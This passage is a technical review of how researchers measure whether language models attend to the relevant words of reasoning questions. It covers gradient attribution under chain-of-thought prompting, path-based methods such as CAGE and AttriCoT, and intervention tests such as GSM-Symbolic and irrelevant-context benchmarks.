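The link between agreement and accuracy probably applies to reasoning. Comparing the human lists with scores from GPT-J, which failed nearly all the word problems, would therefore reveal little about models that can solve them.

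### Recent figures for reasoning questions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how well attribution scores agree with human-marked tokens on arithmetic or commonsense questions. The closest studies mostly derive their reference answers from how the researchers built the data.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* measures this agreement on word problems. The researchers inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of each problem and treated the original sentences as relevant. An original sentence counts as covered if its score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get if the total were split equally among the original sentences. Across five attribution methods and four models with three to eight billion parameters, average coverage ranged from 0.15 to 0.64.

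These figures are hard to interpret because the measure favors methods that spread their scores evenly. If a problem has no more inserted sentences than original ones, a method that gave every sentence the same score would get perfect coverage, while one that correctly gave most of the total to a single crucial sentence would do badly. The study also works with whole sentences, so it can't show whether a model used a particular word, such as "twice" or "legs".

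*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the size of the scores from their location, much as the mean and the share do. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The questions require a chain of two to five facts, so the relevant facts are known from the data. The scores pointed to the right chain as clearly in 69 wrong answers as in 286 correct ones, and their size did not differ significantly between the two groups. Good agreement therefore did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on these questions.

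*DeltaTrace* (2026) measures recall within a budget, which is the share of the annotated evidence a method finds when it may select only a fixed part of the input, such as 10% of the tokens. This suits long texts, where a user can check only a small part. *DeltaTrace* uses this measure on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, but tests the scores by deletion on mathematics problems.

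In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report alignment with "human-annotated tokens", but GPT-4o and GPT-5 had marked the words. They joined an unrelated story to a passage that answers a science question, then measured the share of the score on important words in the science passage minus the share on the story. The values they report, from 4.25 to 5.10, are impossible under this definition. Their method gives no negative scores and the shares add up to one, so the difference can't exceed 1.

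## What changes when the model writes out its reasoning

Wu and colleagues made their lists of relevant tokens to study chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers knew that this made very large models more accurate, but not why. One possible explanation was that written reasoning makes a model focus more on the important words in a question, but in the experiments the scores of those words fell. The fall has several possible causes.

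### The 2023 experiments

The study used three open models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). Each question followed eight example questions with answers, or seven for CommonsenseQA in the prompts as printed. In the standard prompt, the example answers contain no reasoning, so the answer to a coin-flip question is just "The answer is yes." In the chain-of-thought prompt, the same example questions have a short explanation before the answer. For a coin flip, the explanation gives the number of flips, whether that number is even or odd, and which side is up as a result.

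Wu and colleagues compared the two prompts in three experiments:

1. They measured the scores of the listed tokens in all 50 questions of each set, and expected higher scores with written reasoning.
2. They reworded the word problems and the coin flips, and expected the scores to change less between versions when the model wrote out its reasoning. In the reworded cookie problem, for example, the sentence about Amir's 5 cookies comes first.
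3. They ran each of five questions per set 20 times. At every step, the software picked at random from the ten most likely tokens, so the output varied. They expected the scores to vary less between runs with written reasoning.

The first expectation was wrong. With GPT-J, the listed tokens had lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting in all four question sets and with all four gradient methods. The two smaller models gave similar results.

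The other two expectations mostly held. With written reasoning, the average scores for the original and reworded questions were closer together, except for GPT-Neo on the coin flips. Each listed token's scores also varied less across repeated runs, although the difference was less clear for GPT-Neo than for GPT-J on the word problem the researchers plotted. Wu and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's treatment of a question's tokens more stable, which may make its answers more consistently accurate.

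### Scores for mostly wrong answers

In most of their results, chain of thought improved accuracy little or not at all. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 50, first with the standard prompt and then with chain of thought.

| Model | Film reviews | Reworded coin flips | Word problems | Reworded word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 26, 38 | 26, 25 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| GPT-Neo | 25, 34 | 27, 36 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
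| GPT-J | 25, 32 | 37, 35 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

GPT-J got nearly all the word problems wrong, so steadier scores for them aren't evidence that it read the questions better. Its answers look much like guesses. Over 20 runs without written reasoning, it gave between 9 and 16 different answers to each of the five word problems, including 16 for the cookie problem.

All three models clearly improved only on the film reviews. The listed tokens' scores also fell there, so falling scores don't mean a model has become worse at the task.

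On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J answered 19 of the 50 questions correctly with chain of thought. Wu and colleagues found that its written reasoning mentioned the correct option in 23 cases, but in seven of those the model then chose the wrong letter. Asked about the small door behind which people keep canned goods, it wrote that only "cupboard" was a small door and then answered C, although "cupboard" was option D. The prompt may have encouraged this kind of error. In one of its worked examples, the explanation picks "natural habitat", option C, but the answer given is B. The scores for such a question explain the model's choice of letter, which may have little connection to its written reasoning.

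### Smaller scores vary less

When scores shrink, they also vary less in absolute terms, even if they are no more stable relative to their size. Suppose a token scores 10 for the original question and 14 for the reworded one when the model answers directly, but 1.0 and 1.4 when it writes out its reasoning. The gap narrows from 4 to 0.4, but the second score is still 1.4 times the first.

The coefficient of variation allows for this by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean:

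$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}$$

The first pair has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The coefficient is 0.17 for both, although the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls from 4 to 0.04. For gradient times input, where positive and negative scores can cancel, a researcher could divide the standard deviation by the mean absolute score instead.

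Wu and colleagues compared the spread of the scores in plots but did not report it relative to the mean. They point out that, for word problems, the plot with chain of thought covers a far smaller range than the plot without it, and they take this as further support for their conclusion. But the range would also be smaller if all the scores had shrunk. If the question had no effect on the model's output, for example, the scores would be perfectly steady, because they would be zero for every wording and in every run.

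The rewording experiment has other weaknesses. It compares averages over whole question sets, so a rise in one question's scores can cancel a fall in another's. The researchers also reworded the example questions in the prompt, so a change in the scores may not come from the question itself. At least one rewording changed more than the sentence structure. The original version of question 44 uses "Jean" once and "John" elsewhere for the same person, and the new version corrects this.

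In repeated runs without written reasoning, the text before the answer is usually just "The answer is", so the scores differ mainly because the model gives a different answer. With written reasoning, the preceding text varies too. Wu and colleagues note that direct answers to coin-flip questions can only be yes or no, which should make the scores look steadier without written reasoning. The scores still clustered tightly with written reasoning, which is some evidence for their conclusion, but the overall fall in the scores could also have produced that result.

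### A fall in all the scores

The scores of other tokens also fell. When Wu and colleagues plotted the scores of every token in the question and the generated text, high scores were less common with chain of thought in all the question sets and models. The listed tokens may therefore have kept or even increased their share of the total. In the one film review whose scores the researchers show in full, all the scores were smaller with chain of thought, but tokens further from the answer became more important relative to those just before it.

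They suggest that the scores are diluted because the model has to spread its attention over more text. The input does get much longer. In the first coin-flip example, the answer grows from four words in the standard prompt to 43 in the chain-of-thought prompt, and the model then adds its own reasoning. Attention weights within each head add up to one, so extra tokens can leave less for the others. But gradients have no fixed total, so longer text doesn't necessarily make them smaller.

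A researcher could separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning by adding irrelevant text of the same length to the standard prompt. If the scores fell just as much, reasoning would not be needed to explain the fall. Wu and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their chain-of-thought condition also adds reasoning to both the worked examples and the model's own answer, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

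### Direct and mediated dependence

The scores of the question's tokens can also fall because the question now influences the answer through the written reasoning. This is mediated dependence, and a simple model shows how a gradient can miss it. Let $q$ be a number in the question, $m$ a number the model writes in its reasoning, and $y$ the answer:

$$y = 0.1q + 0.9m, \qquad m = q$$

If $q$ rises by 1 while $m$ stays the same, $y$ rises by 0.1. This is the direct effect. But if the model is free to write its reasoning again, $m$ also rises by 1, and $y$ rises by a total of 1.0:

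$$\frac{dy}{dq} = \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.9 \times \frac{dm}{dq}}_{\text{mediated}} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0$$

A gradient taken with the written reasoning held fixed measures only the direct effect of $q$, which is 0.1. If the same model uses $y = q$ when it answers without written reasoning, the gradient is 1.0. Written reasoning therefore appears to reduce the importance of $q$ by 90%, even though the answer depends on $q$ just as much in both cases.

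In the cookie problem, suppose a model has written "Cody eats 3 × 5 = 15 cookies, and 15 + 5 =". If someone changes "three" to "four" in the question but leaves the reasoning alone, the model can still write 20, because the sum is already written out. If it writes the reasoning again, it should get 4 × 5 = 20 and then 20 + 5 = 25. The answer depends on "three", but mostly through the "15" in the reasoning.

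The gradients in the 2023 study treat the written tokens as part of the input. They include the influence of "three" on the model's internal representation of "15", but not the possibility that the model would have written another number. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which would rarely make the model pick a different token.

The same low gradient could also mean that the question has lost most of its influence. If the model wrote the same number whatever the question, $m$ would be constant, and the gradient and the total effect of $q$ would both be 0.1. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure how the question affects the reasoning as well as how the reasoning affects the answer. GPT-J's poor results on the word problems suggest that at least one of these links often failed, so mediated dependence may explain only part of the fall in its scores.

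### When the reasoning loses the question

In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined both links in commonsense questions. They studied questions that a model answers correctly when it responds directly but incorrectly after writing out its reasoning. One question asks what kind of status the bald eagle has. The model's direct answer was "protection". When it wrote out its reasoning, it described the eagle as a symbol of America and chose "america". The reasoning was true but did not address the eagle's status. Another question asks what people use metal to make. The model correctly wrote that they make tools and machines from it, but then chose "metal fabrication shop" instead of "instruments".

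Such cases made up 37% of the errors that Llama2-13B made with written reasoning across five sets of multiple-choice questions, and 29% on CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues also report 33% for GPT-3.5, but the numbers behind it are identical to those they report elsewhere for Baichuan2-13B. Their GPT-3.5 results also differ between two tables on both of the question sets the tables share, so the 33% is probably a mistake.

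These percentages partly reflect how often the model guesses. If its direct and reasoned answers were unrelated, its direct answers would be correct as often on the questions it got wrong after reasoning as on all questions. On Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two people or things a blank refers to, that would be 57%, but the actual figure was 43%. Many of those correct direct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses.

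Written reasoning also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 66.8% to 69.9%. The published figures imply that it changed about 12% of all answers from wrong to right and about 9% from right to wrong.

Li and colleagues sorted 179 of the harmful cases by hand, about half from each of CommonsenseQA and Winogrande. In 54% of the CommonsenseQA cases and 79% of the Winogrande cases, either the reasoning did not fit the question or the answer did not fit the reasoning. Most of the others involved false statements or faulty questions.

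To study how the question affects the reasoning, the researchers took questions where the reasoning had gone wrong, gave the model the correct answer as a hint so that it wrote better reasoning, and compared the two versions. For each layer, they combined attention weights with integrated gradients to estimate how much information passed from the question to the reasoning. Less information passed when the reasoning had gone wrong, and the difference was largest around the 15th layer. A hint could itself change these scores, so they also gave hints for questions where the original reasoning was correct. The difference was smaller there, which suggests that the hint does not fully explain the first result.

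For the step from reasoning to answer, they used an intervention inside the model. They added random noise to its internal representation of the question, the options or the written reasoning, and recorded how far the probability of the chosen answer fell:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P - P^*}{P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability without noise and $P^*$ the probability with it. For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is 0.75. Noise in the question and the options had a large effect in the first attention layer when the model answered correctly, and a much smaller effect when its answer did not fit its reasoning. The question therefore still directly influenced correct answers after the model had written its reasoning. Because a weak direct influence can accompany a mistake, a low score for the question's tokens is not always a harmless result of the model using its written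 reasoning instead.

Li and colleagues then tried to prevent such mistakes. Their first change favours tokens that draw more attention to the question while the model writes its reasoning. Their second puts the question after the reasoning, so it is closer to the answer. Together, the two changes raised Llama2-13B's average accuracy over the five sets from 60.4% to 65.3%. The share of its errors that were on questions it had got right when answering directly fell from 37.1% to 13.5%.

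This supports the idea that the model had been using the question too little. But the two changes did not match the two links closely. On Winogrande, moving the question corrected 58% of the cases in which the reasoning had gone off course, while the change designed for those cases corrected 42%. The researchers had also selected questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so some of the corrections might have come from any change that made it answer again.

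They did not study arithmetic, because Llama2-13B solved only 7.2% of GSM8K without written reasoning. Their findings may not carry over to word problems, where writing out intermediate results is much more useful than writing out reasoning is for the questions they studied.

### The last step before the answer

*What Really Counts?* (Ferrao, Basar and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 250 GSM8K arithmetic problems in English and in human translations into French, German, Chinese and Bengali. Without worked examples, the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems in each language. With eight worked examples and a fixed format for the reasoning, it solved 59.2% in English, 48.8% in French, 37.6% in German, 35.2% in Chinese and 3.6% in Bengali.

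To find out which written steps mattered, the researchers used ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. It removes different combinations of steps, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear model that gives each step a score. In all five languages, the last step before the answer most often had the highest score, as expected if that step contains the final calculation. In the cookie problem, a model that has just written "15 + 5 = 20" needs only to copy the 20.

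Ferrao and colleagues also measured how steeply the scores rose from the first step to the last:

| Language | Slope, correct answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 9.31 | 12.73 |

They suggest that the model may rely too much on a faulty last step when it makes a mistake. The slope was steeper for wrong answers in English, German and Bengali, but slightly less steep in French and Chinese. The Bengali figures mean little, because the model solved only about nine problems and wrote an average of 1.04 steps. In English, the analysis covers only the 54% of responses that followed the required format, and the excluded responses may differ.

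ContextCite scored only the written steps here, so these results do not show how much the question mattered. In a smaller experiment, which they call a case study, Ferrao and colleagues changed the questions themselves, using eight problems each in English, French and German. In one problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11. In the changed version, he does *not* buy the cans, so he still has 5. The model got only two of eight such problems right, and often gave the answer to the original problem. A third version adds an irrelevant sentence saying that Roger drinks 3 cans of soda.

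In all three versions, gradient scores were highest for the last written step, so high scores there did not show whether the model had taken account of "not". The question about Roger's tennis balls is also a standard example in work on chain-of-thought prompting, so the model may have learned the original answer in training.

### Adding up the paths

If the answer depends mostly on the last reasoning step, a researcher can ask what that step depends on, and so on back to the question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* turns this into a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE can use almost any attribution method. It applies the method to each generated token or sentence in turn, scoring how much the question and the text generated before it contributed. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add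 up to one for each generated token or sentence.

The result is a graph in which every arrow runs from an earlier piece of text to a later one. CAGE calculates the influence along a path by multiplying the scores of its arrows. It then adds up the influence of every path from a part of the question to the answer to get that part's total influence.

Suppose a question has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer. The scores are:

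| | First sentence | Second sentence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the reasoning | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Judged by direct influence alone, the second sentence matters three times as much as the first. When the paths through the reasoning are included, the order changes:

$$\text{first sentence} = 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$$

$$\text{second sentence} = 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$$

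For longer texts, let $A$ be the table of scaled scores, with a row and a column for every piece of text, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. CAGE gets all the totals at once from

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The term $A$ contains the direct effects, $A^2$ contains the paths with one intermediate step, and so on. The sum ends because no piece of text can influence an earlier one.

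The researchers tested CAGE on the word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted, using two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models. They compared it with the usual approach, which counts only the question's direct influence on the answer. Coverage is the fraction of original sentences whose score is close to an equal share. In the deletion test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences first and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell, so a lower number is better. The table gives averages over the four models.

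| Underlying method | Coverage, direct only | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct only | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Removing text, change in all predictions | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Replacing text with plausible text | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Removing text, change in the output's probability | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

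CAGE had better coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, with an average gain of 40%. Most of that gain came from the last two methods in the table. For the two gradient-based methods, the gain was small and came mainly from Llama 3 3B. CAGE might therefore have added little to the gradient scores in the 2023 study.

The coverage measure is also somewhat biased towards CAGE, because adding up many paths tends to even out the scores and the measure rewards even scores. The deletion test doesn't have this problem, and CAGE did better on it in all 40 comparisons on the word problems. CAGE also did better in the main comparisons on two other tasks, answering questions about several passages and repeating facts from a list. Including the written reasoning therefore seems to give a better estimate of which sentences matter, although the improvement is often modest.

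CAGE cannot show how much the answer depends on the question overall. Because the scores for each generated item add up to one, CAGE eventually traces all the influence back to the prompt. In the example, 0.58 and 0.42 would still add up to 1 even if the model had largely ignored the question and relied on what it had learned in training. CAGE shows only how the influence divides among the parts of the prompt, so it can't show whether written reasoning makes the answer depend more or less on the question.

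The method also assumes that influence passes proportionally along a path and is never negative. CAGE therefore gives a score of zero to a sentence that makes a wrong answer less likely, even though that sentence affects the result. The researchers report that explanations became much less faithful without these restrictions, because positive and negative scores cancelled out and became unstable along the paths.

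### Direct effects at every step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the links between pieces of text by removing them. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, leaves the rest of the text as it is, and runs the model again to see how likely each later unit has become. If $\bar{\ell}(t)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit $t$, the basic score of an earlier unit $i$ is

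$$\text{score}(i \to t) = \bar{\ell}(t \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \bar{\ell}(t \mid \text{earlier text without } i)$$

AttriCoT gets these scores by fitting a linear model to the results. When it removes only one unit at a time and uses no penalty on large scores, the scores equal the differences in this formula. A text with 30 units requires about 30 runs, and each run provides scores for all the later units.

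Each score is a direct effect because the rest of the text stays fixed. In the example with $q$ and $m$, this approach would find a weak link from the question to the answer, and strong links from the question to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer. It would not give the total effect of 1.0. Multiplying the scores along a path would not give it either, since they measure only how likely the model is to write the same words again. If "three" became "four", the model would be less likely to write "15", but the score doesn't show that it would write "20" instead.

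Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The questions included the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, harder mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. For each unit, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured how much less likely the unit became. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of Thought Anchors, a 2025 method that also removes sentences. Language models that ranked the units by importance did much worse, including the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. But the test measures almost the same thing as AttriCoT's scores, which gives AttriCoT an advantage.

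The scores also show when the models draw on the question. For each unit of the output, Wei and colleagues divided the average score of the question's units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio was high at the start, when a model typically restates the problem. It fell as the reasoning developed, then rose again, usually peaking between halfway and about four fifths of the way through the output. The peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer, but they have not tested this explanation.

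Part of the rise may come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose four units in the question have an average score of 0.3 and four units of reasoning have an average of 0.1. The overall average is 0.2, so the ratio of the question's average to the overall average is 1.5. If the model then writes eight more units that have no influence on the next one, the overall average falls to 0.1 and the ratio doubles to 3, although the question's influence hasn't changed. The question's share of the total score avoids this problem because it stays at 75%. Wei and colleagues also calculated such a share and found a similar but less clear pattern.

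If the models do use the question again late in their reasoning, scores for the final answer alone will miss much of how they use it. Every score in the 2023 study is for the token that gives the model's answer. A model might use "twice" to write the second line of its solution and again to check the result near the end, but "twice" could still score close to zero for the final number.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss the importance of repeated information, and reasoning models often restate the facts of a problem before solving it. Once a model has written that there are 60 animals on the farm, removing the original sentence from the question may change very little. The question then appears unimportant, although the model got the number from it.

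## Testing dependence by changing the question

In an intervention, a researcher changes a word, runs the model again and compares the outputs, which directly tests whether the model depends on that word. Most attribution methods only estimate this dependence, and their estimates often disagree. If the model also writes its reasoning again, the comparison includes the word's effect on the answer through that reasoning (mediated dependence), which a gradient misses.

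The result applies only to the change the researcher made. In the problem about Ginger and Amy's sweets, for example, only some replacements for the starting number change the answer, so the result depends on which replacement the researcher chooses.

### Choosing a change

A researcher can delete a word, mask it or replace it. Deleting or masking "three" leaves the cookie problem without a right answer. Replacing it with "four" gives the problem a new right answer, so the researcher can check both whether the model's answer changes and whether the new answer is correct.

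Changing one word at a time can miss a model's dependence on repeated information. If a problem gives the number of eggs twice, changing only one mention also makes the problem contradict itself, so the researcher has to change both.

Some changes should alter the answer and others should not, and a good test includes both kinds. A model that recites a memorised answer will pass whenever the answer should stay the same. A model that reacts to every change in the text may appear to respond correctly when the answer should change. For the cookie problem, the changes could include:

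| Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| "three" becomes "four" | 25 |
| Amir eats 7 cookies instead of 5 | 28 |
| The question asks only how many Cody eats | 15 |
| Amir eats 4 cookies and Cody eats four times as many | 20 |
| Both people get new names throughout | 20 |
| A new sentence says that Amir's sister has 8 pencils | 20 |

### Separating numbers, operations and surface text

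Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a general method. They divide a word problem into three parts:

- The operands $N$ are the numbers in the problem.
- The operations $O$ are the calculations that the text calls for, such as adding the first number to the second.
- The surface text $S$ is everything else, including the names, the objects and the story.

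The operands and operations determine the correct result, $G$. The model's answer is $R$. If the model solves the problem properly, the numbers and operations affect its answer only by way of the correct result:

$$N, O \rightarrow G \rightarrow R$$

A model may also react to particular numbers because they were common in its training data, or to a story because it is familiar. These influences follow the direct paths $N \rightarrow R$ and $S \rightarrow R$, which bypass the correct result. Stolfo and colleagues offer this as a reasonable standard for judging a model and do not claim to know how people solve such problems.

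The total effect of the numbers includes both paths. To measure it, the researchers change the numbers so that the correct result changes too. To measure the direct effect alone, they change the numbers but keep the correct result the same. A good model should have a high total effect and a low direct effect.

In one of their examples, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, so he has 25. With 10 trees and 15 more, he still has 25. With 12 trees and 16 more, he has 28. Three imaginary models might answer as follows:

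| Problem | Correct result | Model that adds | Model that guesses | Model that repeats 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 13 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 + 15 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 12 + 16 | 28 | 28 | 10 | 25 |

The model that adds changes its first answer only when the correct result changes. The guessing model changes its answer both times, so its total effect is just as high, and only the direct effect distinguishes the two. The third model never changes its answer, so its direct effect is zero, but its total effect is also zero.

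Stolfo and colleagues apply the same method to the text. To measure the direct effect of the surface text, they replace the whole story but keep the numbers and operations. In one pair, the first problem is about a shop that orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts, and the second is about 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a roller coaster. The result is 102 in both. To measure the total effect of the text, they switch to a story that requires a different operation. In one problem, Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, so Charles has 17. In the other, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 more, so she has 29. Both problems contain "6 more", but the first requires subtraction and the second requires addition.

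They could not change the operation without also changing some of the surface text, so they compared the two effects to judge how much the operation matters.

### Two ways to measure a change

Stolfo and colleagues measured how often the model's answer changed, and also how its confidence in the correct results changed. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the correct results before and after the intervention, and $P$ and $P'$ the model's probabilities before and after it. The change in confidence is

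$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g)-P'(g)}{P'(g)}+\frac{P'(g')-P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

Suppose the problem changes from 12 + 13 to 12 + 16. The probability of 25 falls from 0.06 to 0.02, and the probability of 28 rises from 0.02 to 0.06. Both fractions equal 0.04/0.02 = 2, so the change in confidence is 2. The probabilities have moved in the right direction, but the model's most likely answer may have been 30 both times.

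### Results for GPT-J and GPT-3

The researchers put different numbers into 437 problem templates with two numbers and 307 with three. They turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the model's next token was its answer. The 13 models in the main experiments included all three from the 2023 attribution study: GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

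For GPT-J, the total effect of the numbers on confidence was 30 times the direct effect. This is weaker evidence that the model followed the problem than it appears, because GPT-J's answers changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when the correct result changed. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo also responded about equally to both kinds of change. The numbers clearly influenced these models' answers, but mostly not in the way that correct arithmetic requires. A high saliency score for "12" could therefore be accurate even if the model never added 12 to anything.

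GPT-3 Davinci-003, a much larger model trained to follow instructions, did far better on problems with two numbers. Its answer changed in 17% of cases where the correct result stayed the same, and the reported gap between the two effects implies that its answer almost always changed when the correct result changed. But with three numbers, its answer changed in 87% of cases where the correct result stayed the same.

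Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as brittleness, but the model also had to do two calculations before writing any tokens. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) report that Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.1% of variants of GSM8K problems when it had to answer at once and 95.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. The 87% may therefore mean that Davinci-003 could not do the arithmetic in one step, even if it had understood which numbers to use.

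The surface text also mattered. When the result stayed the same, changing the story affected the GPT-3 Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 models at least as much as changing the numbers. For the models without instruction training, changing the numbers had more effect than changing the story.

### Removing the question sentence

As a check, Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from their problems. The total and direct effects became about equal, as one would expect if the model were guessing. The check comes from *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021), where the result was very different.

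Patel and colleagues trained models on complete word problems, then removed the question sentence from the test problems. A model might see that Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5 and Jack gave 3 to Mary, without learning what it should calculate. The table gives the accuracy of their strongest model on two existing collections and on SVAMP, a new collection of 1,000 problems:

| Collection | Full problem | Question removed |
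|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7% | 77.7% |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| SVAMP | 43.8% | 30.8% |

The first two results do not prove that the model ignored the question when it was given. Many stories suggest only one obvious question, which a person could often guess too. SVAMP tests this more directly because many of its problems keep the story and change the question. In one story, the answer is 5 if the question asks how many pens Jack has now, and 8 if it asks about Mary. Without the problems that change the question, the best model's accuracy on SVAMP would have been 13.7 percentage points higher.

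Patel and colleagues also built a model that could not use word order, and it still solved 77.9% of MAWPS and 51.2% of ASDiv-A. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses. The model put all its attention on "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead said that John delivered 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, the model still attended to "every" and multiplied 3 by 24. A person would probably mark "every" as relevant in both problems, so comparing the model's attention with human annotations would not reveal the mistake that changing the question exposed.

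These were small models trained only to write equations for word problems. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* that GPT-3 solved 66% of SVAMP without special prompting. They also tested five later models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, on 287 word problems from several collections. The most recent models solved nearly all the standard problems.

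### Showing only the answer options

In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can remove the question and leave only the options. A model that still does much better than chance must be using hints in the options or items memorized from training.

An early example uses a test in which a model chooses the right ending for a short everyday story. Patel and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues (2017) trained models on the endings alone and matched the best results of the time. This shows that the endings contained hints, but not that a model trained on the full stories would use them. The test with missing question sentences is stronger evidence that models use such hints, because those models had trained on complete problems.

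CommonsenseQA's design limits how accurately a model can answer from the options alone. Because each of the three related concepts was the right answer to one question, someone who saw only "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" would be right a third of the time on average. The two extra wrong options lower chance accuracy to 20%, but a model that could always spot them would score about 33%.

A model that scored far above 33% from the options alone would need another source of information. The extra options might give a hint, since a worker chose them with a particular question in mind. The model might also have memorised the items, which have been public since 2018. To test whether a model uses the question, a researcher could write new questions for the same options, with a different correct answer. Hints in the options and memorised answers would both favour the old answer, so a model that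 switches to the new one must be using the question. To separate hints from memorisation, the researcher could then write new items by the same procedure and check whether hints alone raise the score.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in GSM8K problems to test whether models had memorised the benchmark. They turned 100 problems into templates and made 50 versions of each. A model that solves the original should solve the new versions equally well if the arithmetic is no harder.

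Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1% for Gemma2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, and from 96.0% to 92.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

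*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, it found a significant change in only eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their own results also lose significance under a different test. But with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily miss significance.

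Długosz and colleagues also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones. When they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so its errors apparently came more from the larger numbers than from the reasoning. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was that the models had copied patterns from their training data.

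Replacing a number can therefore change the difficulty of a problem as well as test whether the model uses the number. To keep the difficulty similar, a researcher can choose replacements of similar size and check that the model can do the new calculation when it appears on its own. All the models in the repeat study had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent, so the results give little evidence about the strongest current models.

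### Irrelevant facts

Adding an irrelevant fact to a question should not change the answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* with GSM-IC, which contains many versions of 100 GSM8K problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. They chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago.

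With chain-of-thought prompting, the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than sentences on another topic (to 80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

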